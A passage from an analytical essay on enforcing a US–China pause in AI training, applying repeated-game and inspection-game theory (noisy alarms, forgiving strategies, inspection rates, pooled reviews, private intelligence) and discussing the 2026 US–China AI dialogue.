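The top of the fraction is the number of apparent defections beyond what errors alone would produce on average, and the square root is the usual random variation in that number. After a few opening rounds of ordinary tit-for-tat, the strategy forgives everything while z is below 2. With q = 0.05, it would forgive two alarms in twelve monthly readings and respond to a third. It would forgive nine alarms in a hundred readings, where errors alone would produce five on average, and 28 in four hundred, where they would produce twenty.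 The surplus that a careful cheat can hide therefore falls from 4% of a hundred readings to 2% of four hundred, and this share keeps falling as the record grows.

Waiting for three alarms delays punishment. A country that cheated every month and set off an alarm half the time would take six months on average to produce three alarms.

### Tournaments with noise

Computer tournaments have compared several of these remedies. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran one in which noise made it harder for players to monitor one another. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective.

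In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance that each move would be switched to its opposite. Pavlov repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a poor one. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well, and Pavlov did badly. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful rules become more common, changing the mix of opponents each rule faces. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. When the others had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even faster.

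Wu and Axelrod's tournament favoured contrition in one respect, because an error changed what a player actually did and both players saw the result. Contrition cannot repair an error of observation, such as an intelligence service misreading a photograph, so their result supports contrition more for accidental overruns than for disputed alarms.

Later tournaments used stronger noise and more sophisticated opponents. Au and Nau (2006, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*) entered a 2005 competition with 10% noise, using a program that tried to tell accidents from deliberate changes in behaviour. It learned simple rules for how its opponent played and ignored occasional departures from them. It was the best entry apart from teams of programs that colluded to raise one member's score. Hutter's record-based strategy outscored generous and contrite tit-for-tat against 239 opponents, especially under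 strong noise, but scored lower than programs that also learned to exploit their opponents' weaknesses.

*A new preprint* (2025) reports that in a much larger revival of Axelrod's second tournament, the best of the original entries came 16th. It still recommends generosity when there is noise. This general agreement on generosity deserves more weight than the exact rankings. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. A treaty partner is also a single opponent, unlike a field of 63 programs, and it can study the rules in advance and look for the violations they forgive.

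### Arms races and biased observers

States in an arms race choose how much to build, so they can make smaller concessions and impose smaller punishments. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, George Downs and David Rocke studied how states might use these options. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence a rival's policy through its own actions, for example by cutting its forces and waiting for the rival to follow.

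In Downs and Rocke's simulation, two states begin by building arms at the rate each would choose for itself. One considers a cut without knowing how its rival will respond. The rival may match the change, continue its build-up or practise "cautious reciprocity", answering a cut with a smaller one. Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies against these responses and worked out which was best for each set of beliefs about the rival.

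They also assumed that perceptions were biased, and noted that a larger bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible. The bias compounds when states match the build-ups they see. If each overestimates the other's by 10%, an increase of 100 missiles leads to one of 110, then 121, and so on. An alarm threshold wider than the bias would stop this escalation, though it would also let a rival build a little without provoking a response. Limiting retaliation would help too. In the simulation, the cautious state never responded to an increase by building faster than the rate it would have chosen for itself.

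The right alarm threshold depends on the rival's intentions as well as on the sensors. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modelled a country that does not know whether its partner will violate a treaty regardless, comply regardless or comply only under the threat of detection. A low threshold gives early warning of a determined violator, but with a partner that would comply anyway it produces only false accusations. The threshold changes a partner's behaviour only if that partner can be deterred.

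Retaliation is harder to judge when a government may have failed to restrain its own armed forces or AI companies, because its rival has to decide whether a violation was deliberate policy or a failure of control. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists uncertainty about control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races, along with poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation.

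### A ladder of responses for AI

AI verification would produce many ambiguous alarms. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by an engineer of such systems, proposes devices that record the traffic between chips in a data centre. The inspecting country receives only hashes, short digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if someone altered it. The country can later demand a random sample of the underlying records for checking in a secure facility.

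A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A cheat can hide behind claims of malfunction if inspectors routinely accept them, but the agreement will soon collapse if every fault is treated as a violation. The draft therefore proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough disclosures and investigations that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice.

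A graduated response for an AI pause could have four steps:

| Step | Reason for taking it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained reading | Request an explanation and a larger sample of records |
| Challenge inspection | A late or unconvincing answer | Send inspectors to the site while the suspect machines stand idle |
| Matched limited resumption | Strong evidence of a violation, or refusal of an inspection | Resume training up to the size of the suspected violation, for a fixed time |
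| Full withdrawal | Continued cheating, or discovery of a large secret programme | End the pause |

Each remedy has a place on this ladder. A query gives a country the chance to admit an accidental overrun and accept a penalty, as contrition requires. Inspectors can keep small unexplained anomalies on file and look for a pattern. Matching limits the size of the retaliation, and the fixed term ends it without further negotiation.

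Investigating before punishing can make the pause more valuable. Suppose a query and an inspection clear 80% of falsely accused countries but also mistakenly clear 20% of accused cheats. The yearly chance of punishment then falls from 5% to 1% for a country that complies and from 50% to 40% for one that cheats. A two-year race still deters cheating, and the average value of the pause rises from 2.37 to 2.47.

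The countries should publish these steps in advance, because a penalty can't deter a rival that learns of it only after violating the pause. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs treats enforcement as a strategy for shaping what governments expect to happen if they cheat, and punishment as only one part of that strategy.

The most serious objection is that an AI race cannot simply stop after two years, because governments that resume training will keep the new models and methods when the punishment ends. Suppose each year of resumed racing carries a 20% chance that the countries can never restore the pause. With a two-year race, the average value of the agreement falls from 2.37 to 2.07, slightly below its value with a reversible ten-year race. But the risk of permanent collapse also deters cheating, so a one-year race would now be enough, raising the value to 2.22. Irreversibility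 that hurts both sides is therefore a reason to resume training later and for less time. If the race gave the country that cheated a lasting lead, the threat of resuming it might not deter cheating at all.

Leniency also gives a cheater more time. If the query and inspection take six weeks and a secret programme needs ten weeks to produce a decisive lead, the alarm has to come within the first four weeks, even if the rival could respond effectively as soon as the inspection ends.

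However, the early steps need not let the accused country gain capability during those weeks. The suspect machines can sit idle under seal while inspectors travel, and the hashes prevent the accused country from rewriting its records unnoticed. Meanwhile, the accusing country can reserve chips and prepare its own training run without starting it. If the accused country refuses to stop the machines, the accusing country can move straight to limited resumption. These precautions do little about a second, undiscovered site, where training could continue throughout the investigation. For a ten-week programme, the agreement would have to forbid an earlier and more visible stage, such as assembling the chips, so that the alarm came before training began.

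## Inspections and time to detection

The detection probability p depends partly on the inspectors, who decide how often to visit and how strong the evidence must be before they raise an alarm. A state that intends to cheat plans around those decisions. Inspection games model this contest between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected state that may gain by breaking the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious studies in the early 1960s.

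### How often to inspect

Consider one site in one period. The state complies or violates, and the inspector decides whether to visit without knowing which. The state gains g from a violation if the inspector misses it and loses L if the inspector catches it. (L no longer stands for the length of a race.) A visit detects a violation with probability β. The inspector loses k on each visit and D on each missed violation. The table uses g = 1, L = 4, β = 0.5, k = 0.1 and D = 2.

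| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Inspector −0.1, state 0 | Inspector −1.1, state −1.5 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −2, state 1 |

In equilibrium, the inspector chooses at random whether to inspect and the state chooses at random whether to comply, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the state always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the state would violate. The inspector would then resume inspections and the state would return to compliance, so no fixed plan is stable.

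Let x be the inspection rate. A violation is worth g − xβ(g + L) to the state, because each detection replaces a gain of g with a loss of L. Compliance is worth zero, so the state is indifferent when:

x = g / (β(g + L)) = 1 / (0.5 × 5) = 40%

Let y be the violation rate. A visit costs k and saves the inspector yβD on average, so the inspector is indifferent when:

y = k / (βD) = 0.1 / (0.5 × 2) = 10%

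The penalty L affects only the inspection rate. If it rises from 4 to 9, the inspector visits 20% of the time instead of 40%, and the state still violates 10% of the time. At the old inspection rate, the harsher penalty would have stopped all violations, but an inspector with nothing to catch would cut back its visits until cheating was worth the risk again. The inspector's average loss stays at k/β, or 0.2 per period, because the savings from fewer visits are offset by the harm from more undetected violations.

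Better instruments reduce violations. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the violation rate falls to 6.25%. The inspection rate also falls, to 25%, so the chance of catching any particular violation stays at 20%. In a broader analysis of agreements without an outside enforcer, Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found the same paradox that countries use verification technology less often when it is better. If β is below 20%, violating would be worthwhile even if the inspector came every time.

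The result about penalties depends on who benefits from them. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the operator keeps the fines. The share of passengers who travel without paying then equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine does reduce evasion.

Arms control tends to work the other way, because a caught violation usually hurts the inspector too. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this a standard assumption, since a violation means the inspection regime has failed. Suppose catching a violation starts a race that lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. Detection then saves the inspector only D − 1, and the violation rate doubles to 20%. A harsher punishment that falls on both sides can lead to more cheating, because it makes the inspector less willing to inspect.

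### Announcing the inspection rate

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler modified the game so that the inspector could commit to a random schedule before the state chose. The inspector could use a roulette wheel, for example, as long as the state could verify the odds. If the inspector commits to visiting 41% of the time, a violation is worth −0.025 to the state, so it complies. The inspector loses about 0.04 per period in visiting costs, compared with 0.2 before.

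A harsher penalty is useful under this arrangement. With L = 9, the inspector can commit to an inspection rate just above 20% and still deter every violation. It no longer matters that catching a violation would hurt the inspector, because no violations occur.

The inspector must be unable to go back on its commitment. Once the state complies, every visit wastes k, so an inspector free to skip visits would start skipping them. A treaty could remove that freedom by fixing the inspection rate and setting the dates by public random draw.

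An announced rate also has to allow for mistakes about the state's motives. If a violation is actually worth 2 to the state, a 41% rate is too low to deter it, and the inspector would have to visit more than two thirds of the time. Weissenberger describes an earlier approach to this uncertainty that maximises "excess deterrence", although he calls it ad hoc.

Arms control officials have objected to the starting assumption of such models that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is the state's best choice requires working out what the state would get from a violation.

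### When inspections run out

Treaties often limit the number of inspections. In a 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspected state can count the visits and commits at most one violation. A visit always detects a violation committed in the same period but never one committed in another.

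Von Stengel solved a more general version of this game. With n periods, m visits and g = 1, the state's expected gain is:

(n − 1 choose m) / [Lᵐ + nLᵐ⁻¹ + … + (n choose m)]

The expression "n choose m" is the number of ways to pick m periods out of n. For twelve monthly periods and L = 4, the state's expected gain is 0.69 with one visit, 0.22 with three and 0.008 with six.

With a single visit, the inspector gives each of the first eleven months a chance of 1/16 and December a chance of 5/16. A state that violates in January escapes with probability 15/16, for an expected gain of 0.69. It can also wait and violate safely after the visit, provided the visit comes before December. The probability of that is 11/16, so the expected gain is again 0.69.

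If the inspector commits to this schedule as in Maschler's game, the state complies as long as any visits remain and violates after the last one. With three visits a year, there is a 22% chance that they run out early enough for a violation, and the inspector never catches that violation. If the inspector instead decided at random each month whether to visit, with slightly more than a 20% chance of a visit, the state would be completely deterred. This would require about 2.4 visits a year on average, fewer than the quota of three, and the state could never be sure that it had seen the last one. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could use a public random device and specify an overall frequency of visits instead of a fixed number.

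His version also allows repeated violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many visits and periods are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing which violations it has missed.

### How strong the evidence must be

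Inspections sometimes raise false alarms, a problem Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty treated at length in their 1996 book *Compliance Quantified*. Their chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that the inspector and the inspected party both want to avoid false alarms, so a zero-sum model does not fit.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Like a statistician, an inspector chooses how much evidence to require before rejecting the assumption that nothing is wrong, but the inspected state can change its behavior in response to that choice.

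Suppose the inspector always checks and a false alarm costs the state f. With p and q as before, the state complies if the expected cost of false alarms is no worse than the expected result of a violation, −fq ≥ g(1 − p) − Lp. This gives:

p ≥ (g + fq) / (g + L)

With g = 1, L = 4 and f = 1, p must be at least 0.2 + 0.2q. False alarms make compliance less attractive, so deterrence requires a higher detection probability.

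The best alarm threshold is the highest one that still deters the state, because it produces the fewest false alarms. Suppose readings from a compliant data centre follow a bell curve and a violation raises the average by two standard deviations. The inspector can set the threshold about 2.8 standard deviations above normal, with a false-alarm probability of 0.23%. If a violation raises the average by one standard deviation, the threshold must fall to about 1.8, and the false-alarm probability rises to 3.5%.

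This solution again requires the inspector to announce the threshold credibly. If the inspector could decide each time whether to check, it would choose not to check a state that was sure to comply, since checking could only produce a false alarm and leave the inspector worse off. The state would then have no reason to comply.

Successful deterrence can make alarms harder to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that a better system may give more ambiguous evidence, although American officials wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. Suppose an old system raises an alarm after 50% of violations and 5% of compliant periods, and the state violates in 10% of periods. An alarm then indicates a violation in 53% of cases. If a new system raises an alarm after 80% of violations and 2% of compliant periods, and deters the state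 from violating in all but 1% of periods, its alarms are right in only 29% of cases. Governments that judge a system by how often its alarms are correct may reject the one that deters better.

### Inspecting in time

In the models so far, a violation counts as caught no matter how late an inspection finds it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time within which inspectors must find a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. The critical time plays the same role as the response window, and nuclear inspectors set timeliness goals for a similar reason.

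Avenhaus shows how an inspection partway through the year can shorten a violation. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, but the state gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. If a full year of cheating is worth 1 to the state and there is no earlier inspection, the penalty must be at least 1 to deter cheating.

The next case adds one interim inspection, on a date the state can observe, with a 50% chance of detecting a violation already under way. Ignoring false alarms, the best date is four months into the year. A state that starts cheating in January can expect to cheat for eight months, since it gets four if the interim inspection catches it and twelve if not. A state that waits for the inspectors to leave also gets eight. A penalty of 0.67 is now enough to deter cheating.

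If the interim inspection detects every violation, the best date is halfway through the year, and the necessary penalty falls to 0.5. If the inspector also chooses the date at random and the state cannot see whether the inspection has taken place, a penalty of 0.37 is enough, because the state can no longer wait until after the inspection to commit a violation. Remote readings from chips might provide the same advantage if the state cannot tell which readings the inspector examines.

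### More patience, faster action and earlier reports

Reporting inspection results sooner and reacting to them faster can make cooperation harder. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) separated three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information sooner. Under imperfect monitoring, more patience always improves the prospects for cooperation, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when players are already patient.

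The yearly alarm with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 shows why delayed reports can help. Under joint penalties, that pause was worth at most about 2.42 a year, because each compliant country lost at least 0.078 to false alarms.

Now suppose the inspectorate seals its yearly readings, opens them every two years and calls for punishment only if both are alarming. Cheating in one of the two years raises the chance of punishment from q² to pq. Without discounting within the review period, deterrence requires q(p − q)Z ≥ T − C, where Z is the future payoff that each country loses in a punishment. The expected loss from false punishment, q²Z, is again 0.078, but the countries bear it every two years instead of every year. A review every K years would cut the average yearly loss to 0.078/K.

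Pooling works by making punishment rarer and much more severe. In this example Z rises from about 1.6 to more than 31, which exceeds the loss from permanent racing at δ = 0.95. A two-year review of this kind would work only if δ were at least about 0.96.

The readings must also stay sealed. If the countries learned that the first year's reading was clean, they would know that no punishment could follow this review, and each could safely cheat in the second year. The hashes described in the last section could help keep the readings sealed.

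### Bad news and missing good news

Reacting quickly does less harm with some kinds of evidence than with others. Pearce and colleagues compared two kinds of signals, one that arrives more often when someone cheats and one that arrives more often when everyone cooperates.

A whistleblower's report is bad news because it suggests cheating. Suppose reports arrive at an average rate of 0.5 a year if China is cheating and 0.05 a year if it is complying. Over a short interval, the probability of a report shrinks by the same proportion in both cases, so a report is still ten times as likely if China is cheating. The governments can respond to each report as it arrives and sustain limited cooperation.

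Good news might be a certificate that inspectors issue after matching a random sample of a data centre's records to approved work. Suppose they issue an average of four certificates a year if China complies and one a year if it cheats. Only a missing certificate can count against China. A year without one has a probability of 1.8% if China complies and 37% if it cheats, so it is about 20 times as likely under cheating. A month without one has a probability of 72% if China complies and 92% if it cheats, so it is only 1.28 times as likely under cheating.

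That is below the required minimum ratio of 1.47, so governments that judged each month separately could not sustain the pause, however patient they were. They would have to wait at least six or seven weeks before drawing any conclusion from a missing certificate. Over a shorter interval, a missing certificate is weak evidence of a violation because it is normal even when everyone complies.

### When quick reactions destroy cooperation

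Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found a more extreme limit. In their model, two firms sell the same product and watch a noisy market price. If the firms can change their output quickly enough, they cannot collude, even if they treat each other unequally or pay each other. The result requires that information arrive continuously and with noise, without sudden events, and that the price depend only on total output, as in Green and Porter's model.

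Over a short interval, a firm gains little by cheating, but the evidence of cheating is also weak. If the interval becomes a hundred times shorter, the gain from cheating in it falls by a factor of a hundred, but the false-alarm probability needed to deter that cheating falls by only about a factor of ten. Since there are a hundred times as many intervals, price wars start about ten times as often, and as the interval keeps shrinking they eliminate all the gains from collusion.

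The firms would make fewer mistakes if they judged two intervals together, but they cannot if they see the first result in time to react to it. After a high price, each firm can safely produce more. After a low price, each hopes the other will help prevent a price war. Both firms have a reason to overproduce from the start. The best interval is therefore neither very short nor very long. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo likewise found that the ability to react quickly no longer helped collusion in a laboratory market when prices were noisy.

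Sannikov and Skrzypacz use a cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, to illustrate the problem. Its members first tried to hold a target price. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was overproducing, but the executives could not prove it from the price. The cartel then had its trade association collect each firm's output every month, and any firm that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The new system worked with monthly totals and identified the firm at fault.

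An AI agreement could avoid the same conditions. A running estimate of world computing would resemble the lysine price, but site inspections identify the country involved, and a hidden data centre would be discovered suddenly. Identifying the country helps less if errors affect both countries' readings in the same way. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that strong correlation between the signals about two players also substantially limits cooperation.

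### How long governments can wait

Pooling evidence takes time. Suppose monthly readings have p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, with independent errors. A government can respond to every alarming reading or wait for a review that counts several together.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm within a year of compliance | Violation detected within 10 weeks | Within 6 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
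| Any alarming monthly reading | 46% | 75% | 98% | More than 99% |
| At least 2 of 3, reviewed quarterly | 2.9% | 0% | 75% | 94% |
| At least 3 of 6, reviewed half-yearly | 0.4% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| At least 4 of 12, reviewed yearly | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 93% |

*The violation begins just after a review and continues throughout.*

A quarterly review is much better than a monthly one if the response window is a year. It cuts the yearly risk of a false alarm from 46% to 2.9% and still finds 94% of violations in time. But if a secret programme needs only ten weeks, a violator can start just after one review and finish three weeks before the next. AI progress could worsen this problem by shortening the response window.

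A single detection probability does not capture this difference. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when payoffs lose value over time, an inspector can compare tests by the average wait for a false alarm under compliance and for a true alarm under violation. Responding to every monthly reading gives an average wait of 20 months for a false alarm and two months for a true one. The quarterly rule raises the wait for a false alarm to about 34 years and the wait for a true one to six months. This is a great improvement if six months is soon enough to detect a violation.

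Taking readings more often does not necessarily solve the problem. Twelve weekly readings are as good as twelve monthly ones only if each contains as much independent evidence. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, dividing the same flow of information into shorter intervals adds no information. The inspectors need new evidence, such as from more records or a different kind of sensor.

With a ten-week window, each monthly reading must be reliable enough to act on by itself. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, each reading's false-alarm probability (q) would have to be about 0.43% instead of 5%. Its probability of detecting a violation (p) would still have to be 50% to give a 75% chance of an alarm in time. The ratio of p to q would then be about 117, compared with 10 for the readings in the table.

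## Private evidence and national intelligence

Most of the calculations so far assumed a joint inspectorate whose readings both governments see. But one side's own intelligence would be more likely to discover a hidden data centre. Under such private monitoring, trigger strategies can fail even if the sensors are excellent.

### Why a private alarm goes unanswered

Suppose the United States and China each run their own yearly check on the other, with p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and independent errors. As before, δ = 0.95. Each plans to keep the pause until its own check first raises an alarm, and then to race forever. In the first year both comply, but the American check raises an alarm.

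The United States expects China to follow the strategy, so it concludes that China complied and that the alarm is false. In Green and Porter's cartel, firms make the same inference but still start a price war, because every firm saw the low price. Here only the United States saw the alarm. There is a 95% chance that China's own check was clean, in which case China will keep the pause next year. The table gives the total discounted value of each American response.

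| | China still keeps the pause (95%) | China has had a false alarm and races (5%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States races forever** | 24.2 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| **United States ignores the alarm** | 31.6 | 19.2 | 31.0 |

Racing earns 3.2 a year until China notices, and 1.0 a year afterwards. Ignoring the alarm preserves a pause that is probably still intact. The United States would prefer to race only if it were at least 91% sure that China would race too.

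China can work out whether the United States would ignore an alarm in the first year. If it would, China can cheat that year without being punished, so the threat no longer deters it. If the United States instead carried out the threat against a compliant China, China would see an unprovoked violation.

Better sensors make the problem worse. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, racing after the first alarm is worth 22.2, while ignoring it is worth 41.8. The chance that China also had a false alarm is now only 1%, and the pause is worth more because false alarms rarely end it.

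Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that such games are difficult because the players lack common information. Each government has to guess what the other has seen and what the other believes about its own evidence.

The argument depends on Washington being certain beforehand that China meant to comply. If Washington instead thought there was a 10% chance that China would race from the start, one alarm would raise that to 53%, still too low to justify racing. A second alarm in a row would raise it to about 92%, which is high enough, so some initial doubt about China makes punishment credible.

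### Theoretical repairs

In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi showed how players could create such doubt deliberately. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, explain his construction for a prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect private signals. At the start, each player chooses at random between the trigger strategy and permanent defection. A bad signal may therefore mean that the rival chose permanent defection, so punishing makes sense.

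The probabilities must leave each player indifferent between the two strategies. In the AI game with δ = 0.33, just above the perfect-monitoring threshold, each country would race from the start with about 9% probability. The method fails for patient players. With δ = 0.95, the pause is so valuable that a country would be indifferent only if its rival were about 99% likely to race.

Sekiguchi's solution was to divide the game into several games that the players play in rotation, which makes the next round of each one more distant and less valuable. For δ = 0.95, the rotation that keeps initial racing lowest takes 22 years, because 0.95²² is about 0.324. Each country would then race from the start in about 4% of the games, but it would not respond to a 2027 violation until 2049, so no government could use this as a rule for AI.

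Another approach is to make the private signals nearly public. For example, both governments might read the same inspectorate's annual bulletin, with a small chance that one misreads it. In 2002 Mailath and Morris proved that an equilibrium with public signals remains an equilibrium after this change if its incentives are strict and each player is always almost sure that the others are at the same point in the strategy. Strategies with bounded recall, which depend only on a fixed number of recent signals, meet the second condition when the signals are close enough to public. If countries race only when one of the last two bulletins was alarming, a misreading stops affecting their behavior after two years.

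Permanent punishment can fail this test. Suppose the probability of a clean bulletin is 50% if one country is racing and 25% if both are. The United States reads an alarm, starts racing and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that China misread the bulletin as clean. Each clean bulletin that follows doubles the odds that China missed the alarm. After ten, the odds are about even, and after twenty the United States is almost certain that China is still keeping the pause, so it would rather stop punishing. A run that long is very unlikely, so this failure matters less in practice than the one with independent signals.

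Forgetting old evidence has drawbacks. Mailath and Morris cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, who found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, symmetric strategies with bounded recall support far fewer payoffs. A government that forgot old evidence would also have to ignore a pattern of small anomalies once the oldest of them dropped out of the record.

Belief-free strategies remove the need to guess what the rival has seen. Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, developed them in 2002. Each player randomises its responses so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever either has observed.

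For the AI pause, let a be the chance that a country starts racing after an alarm. Once it is racing, let b be its chance of returning to restraint after a clean reading and d its chance of returning after an alarm. Let Z be what its rival loses when it switches from restraint to racing. The rival is indifferent when:

δ(p − q)aZ = T − C = 0.7

δ(p − q)(b − d)Z = R − S = 0.4

With p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, one solution has a = 0.88, b = 1, d = 0.50 and Z = 1.87. Each country averages about 2.42 a year, the most an agreement with joint penalties could give it under a public alarm. The rule resembles generous tit-for-tat because a country following it forgives 12% of alarms and returns to restraint quickly.

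The weakness is that China must be exactly indifferent between cheating and restraint. If a breakout were worth 3.3 to China instead of 3.2, China would cheat whenever it expected American restraint. If a breakout were worth 3.1, China would prefer to restrain itself in those years, but then it would have no reason to race after an alarm, and the United States could cheat safely. Neither government knows the other's payoffs this precisely. A cabinet would also have to choose at random whether to resume an arms race and then accept the result.

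The most practical solution is for players to communicate. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who publicly announce their private signals. The signals themselves stay private, but everyone hears the same announcements, so all players know what to base their next move on.

But the players need a reason to tell the truth. If an American report of an alarm starts a joint race, the United States loses too, so it would rather keep quiet. If the report instead triggers the unequal arrangement described earlier, in which the United States advances in one year out of four, the American average would rise from 2.5 to about 2.68, which would reward false accusations. The penalty should hurt China without affecting the United States, as a fine paid to a third party might.

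Takuo Sugaya's 2022 general folk theorem does not require announcements. It shows that for almost every kind of private monitoring, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. The players in Sugaya's proof communicate through their actions, so the United States and China would have to use patterns of restraint and racing as a code.

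A proof that such strategies exist does not give governments a rule they can follow. There are many equilibria, and two governments following different ones could end up racing. Each would also need to know the other's p and q, which means knowing how good the other's spies are. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on what weak evidence can support still applies.

### Using secret evidence

Suppose an informant in a Chinese laboratory tells the United States about a forbidden training run. If Washington publishes the details, China may identify the informant and close the gap in its secrecy, which would weaken deterrence for years. With q = 0.05 and permanent punishment, deterrence requires p to be at least 9.8%, so a disclosure that cut p from 50% to 9% would leave the pause unprotected.

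If Washington retaliates without explaining why, its response looks unprovoked. If it makes the accusation but withholds the evidence, other countries cannot tell whether it discovered a violation or invented one. The United States and Russia argued for years over an alleged violation of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, partly because much of the evidence was secret.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim about AI, saying that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence. The Reuters report of his remarks, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, gives no evidence for the claim. It may be true, but Beijing could easily dismiss it as an argument for tighter chip controls, which Bessent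 defended in the same interview. A claim about a secret training run would be even harder to check, because a cyberattack at least leaves traces with its victims.

International organisations can sometimes act on secret evidence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They argue that governments often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, became better at shielding intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other changes in nuclear inspection may explain part of the fall, but the increase in sharing directly supports their argument.

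An inspectorate can also turn a private tip into evidence that both sides see. Suppose the United States passes every alarm from its private check, still with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, to inspectors who then visit the site. They confirm 80% of the real violations they are tipped about and wrongly report a violation after 2% of false tips. Their finding is therefore a public alarm with p = 0.4 and q = 0.001. Even with permanent punishment, the pause would be worth about 2.47 a year, compared with 1.77 if the original alarm were public and both countries acted on it directly.

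The same step protects against invented tips, which have only a 2% chance of leading to a finding against a country that complied. An accuser might still invent a tip so that inspectors disrupt a rival's data centre or learn its commercial secrets. A treaty could limit the number of requests or charge the accuser for inspections that find nothing.

A commission made up only of American and Chinese officials could not keep American intelligence from China, because the Chinese officials would read it. Protecting it requires a separate staff that both governments trust. Even then, the choice of site to inspect may reveal the source. If only thirty people know about a hidden data centre, China can infer from an inspector's arrival that one of them probably talked, or that a satellite detected more than China had thought possible.

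Secrecy also gives influence to the governments that supply the intelligence, as Carnegie and Carson point out, and it conflicts with the organisation's commitment to openness. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also sees risks for the agencies that share intelligence and the organisations that receive it, but concludes that sharing is critical to effective verification.

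Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations may weaken an international order by showing how common they are and by making each one seem more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this disclose violations selectively. In an AI pact among many countries, news that three members had cheated might persuade the others that the pact was failing. The theory of public monitoring omits this effect because the players in its models already know how often everyone is expected to cheat.

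### The US–China dialogue

An official channel between the American and Chinese governments would let either one explain an alarm before acting on it. Earlier attempts to set up such a channel met with distrust. American officials came to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side dismissed the concern as nearly theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

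The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month. They scheduled the second for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear whether that round took place as planned.

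The channel's rules were still undecided before the November talks. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two sides needed to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to report. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

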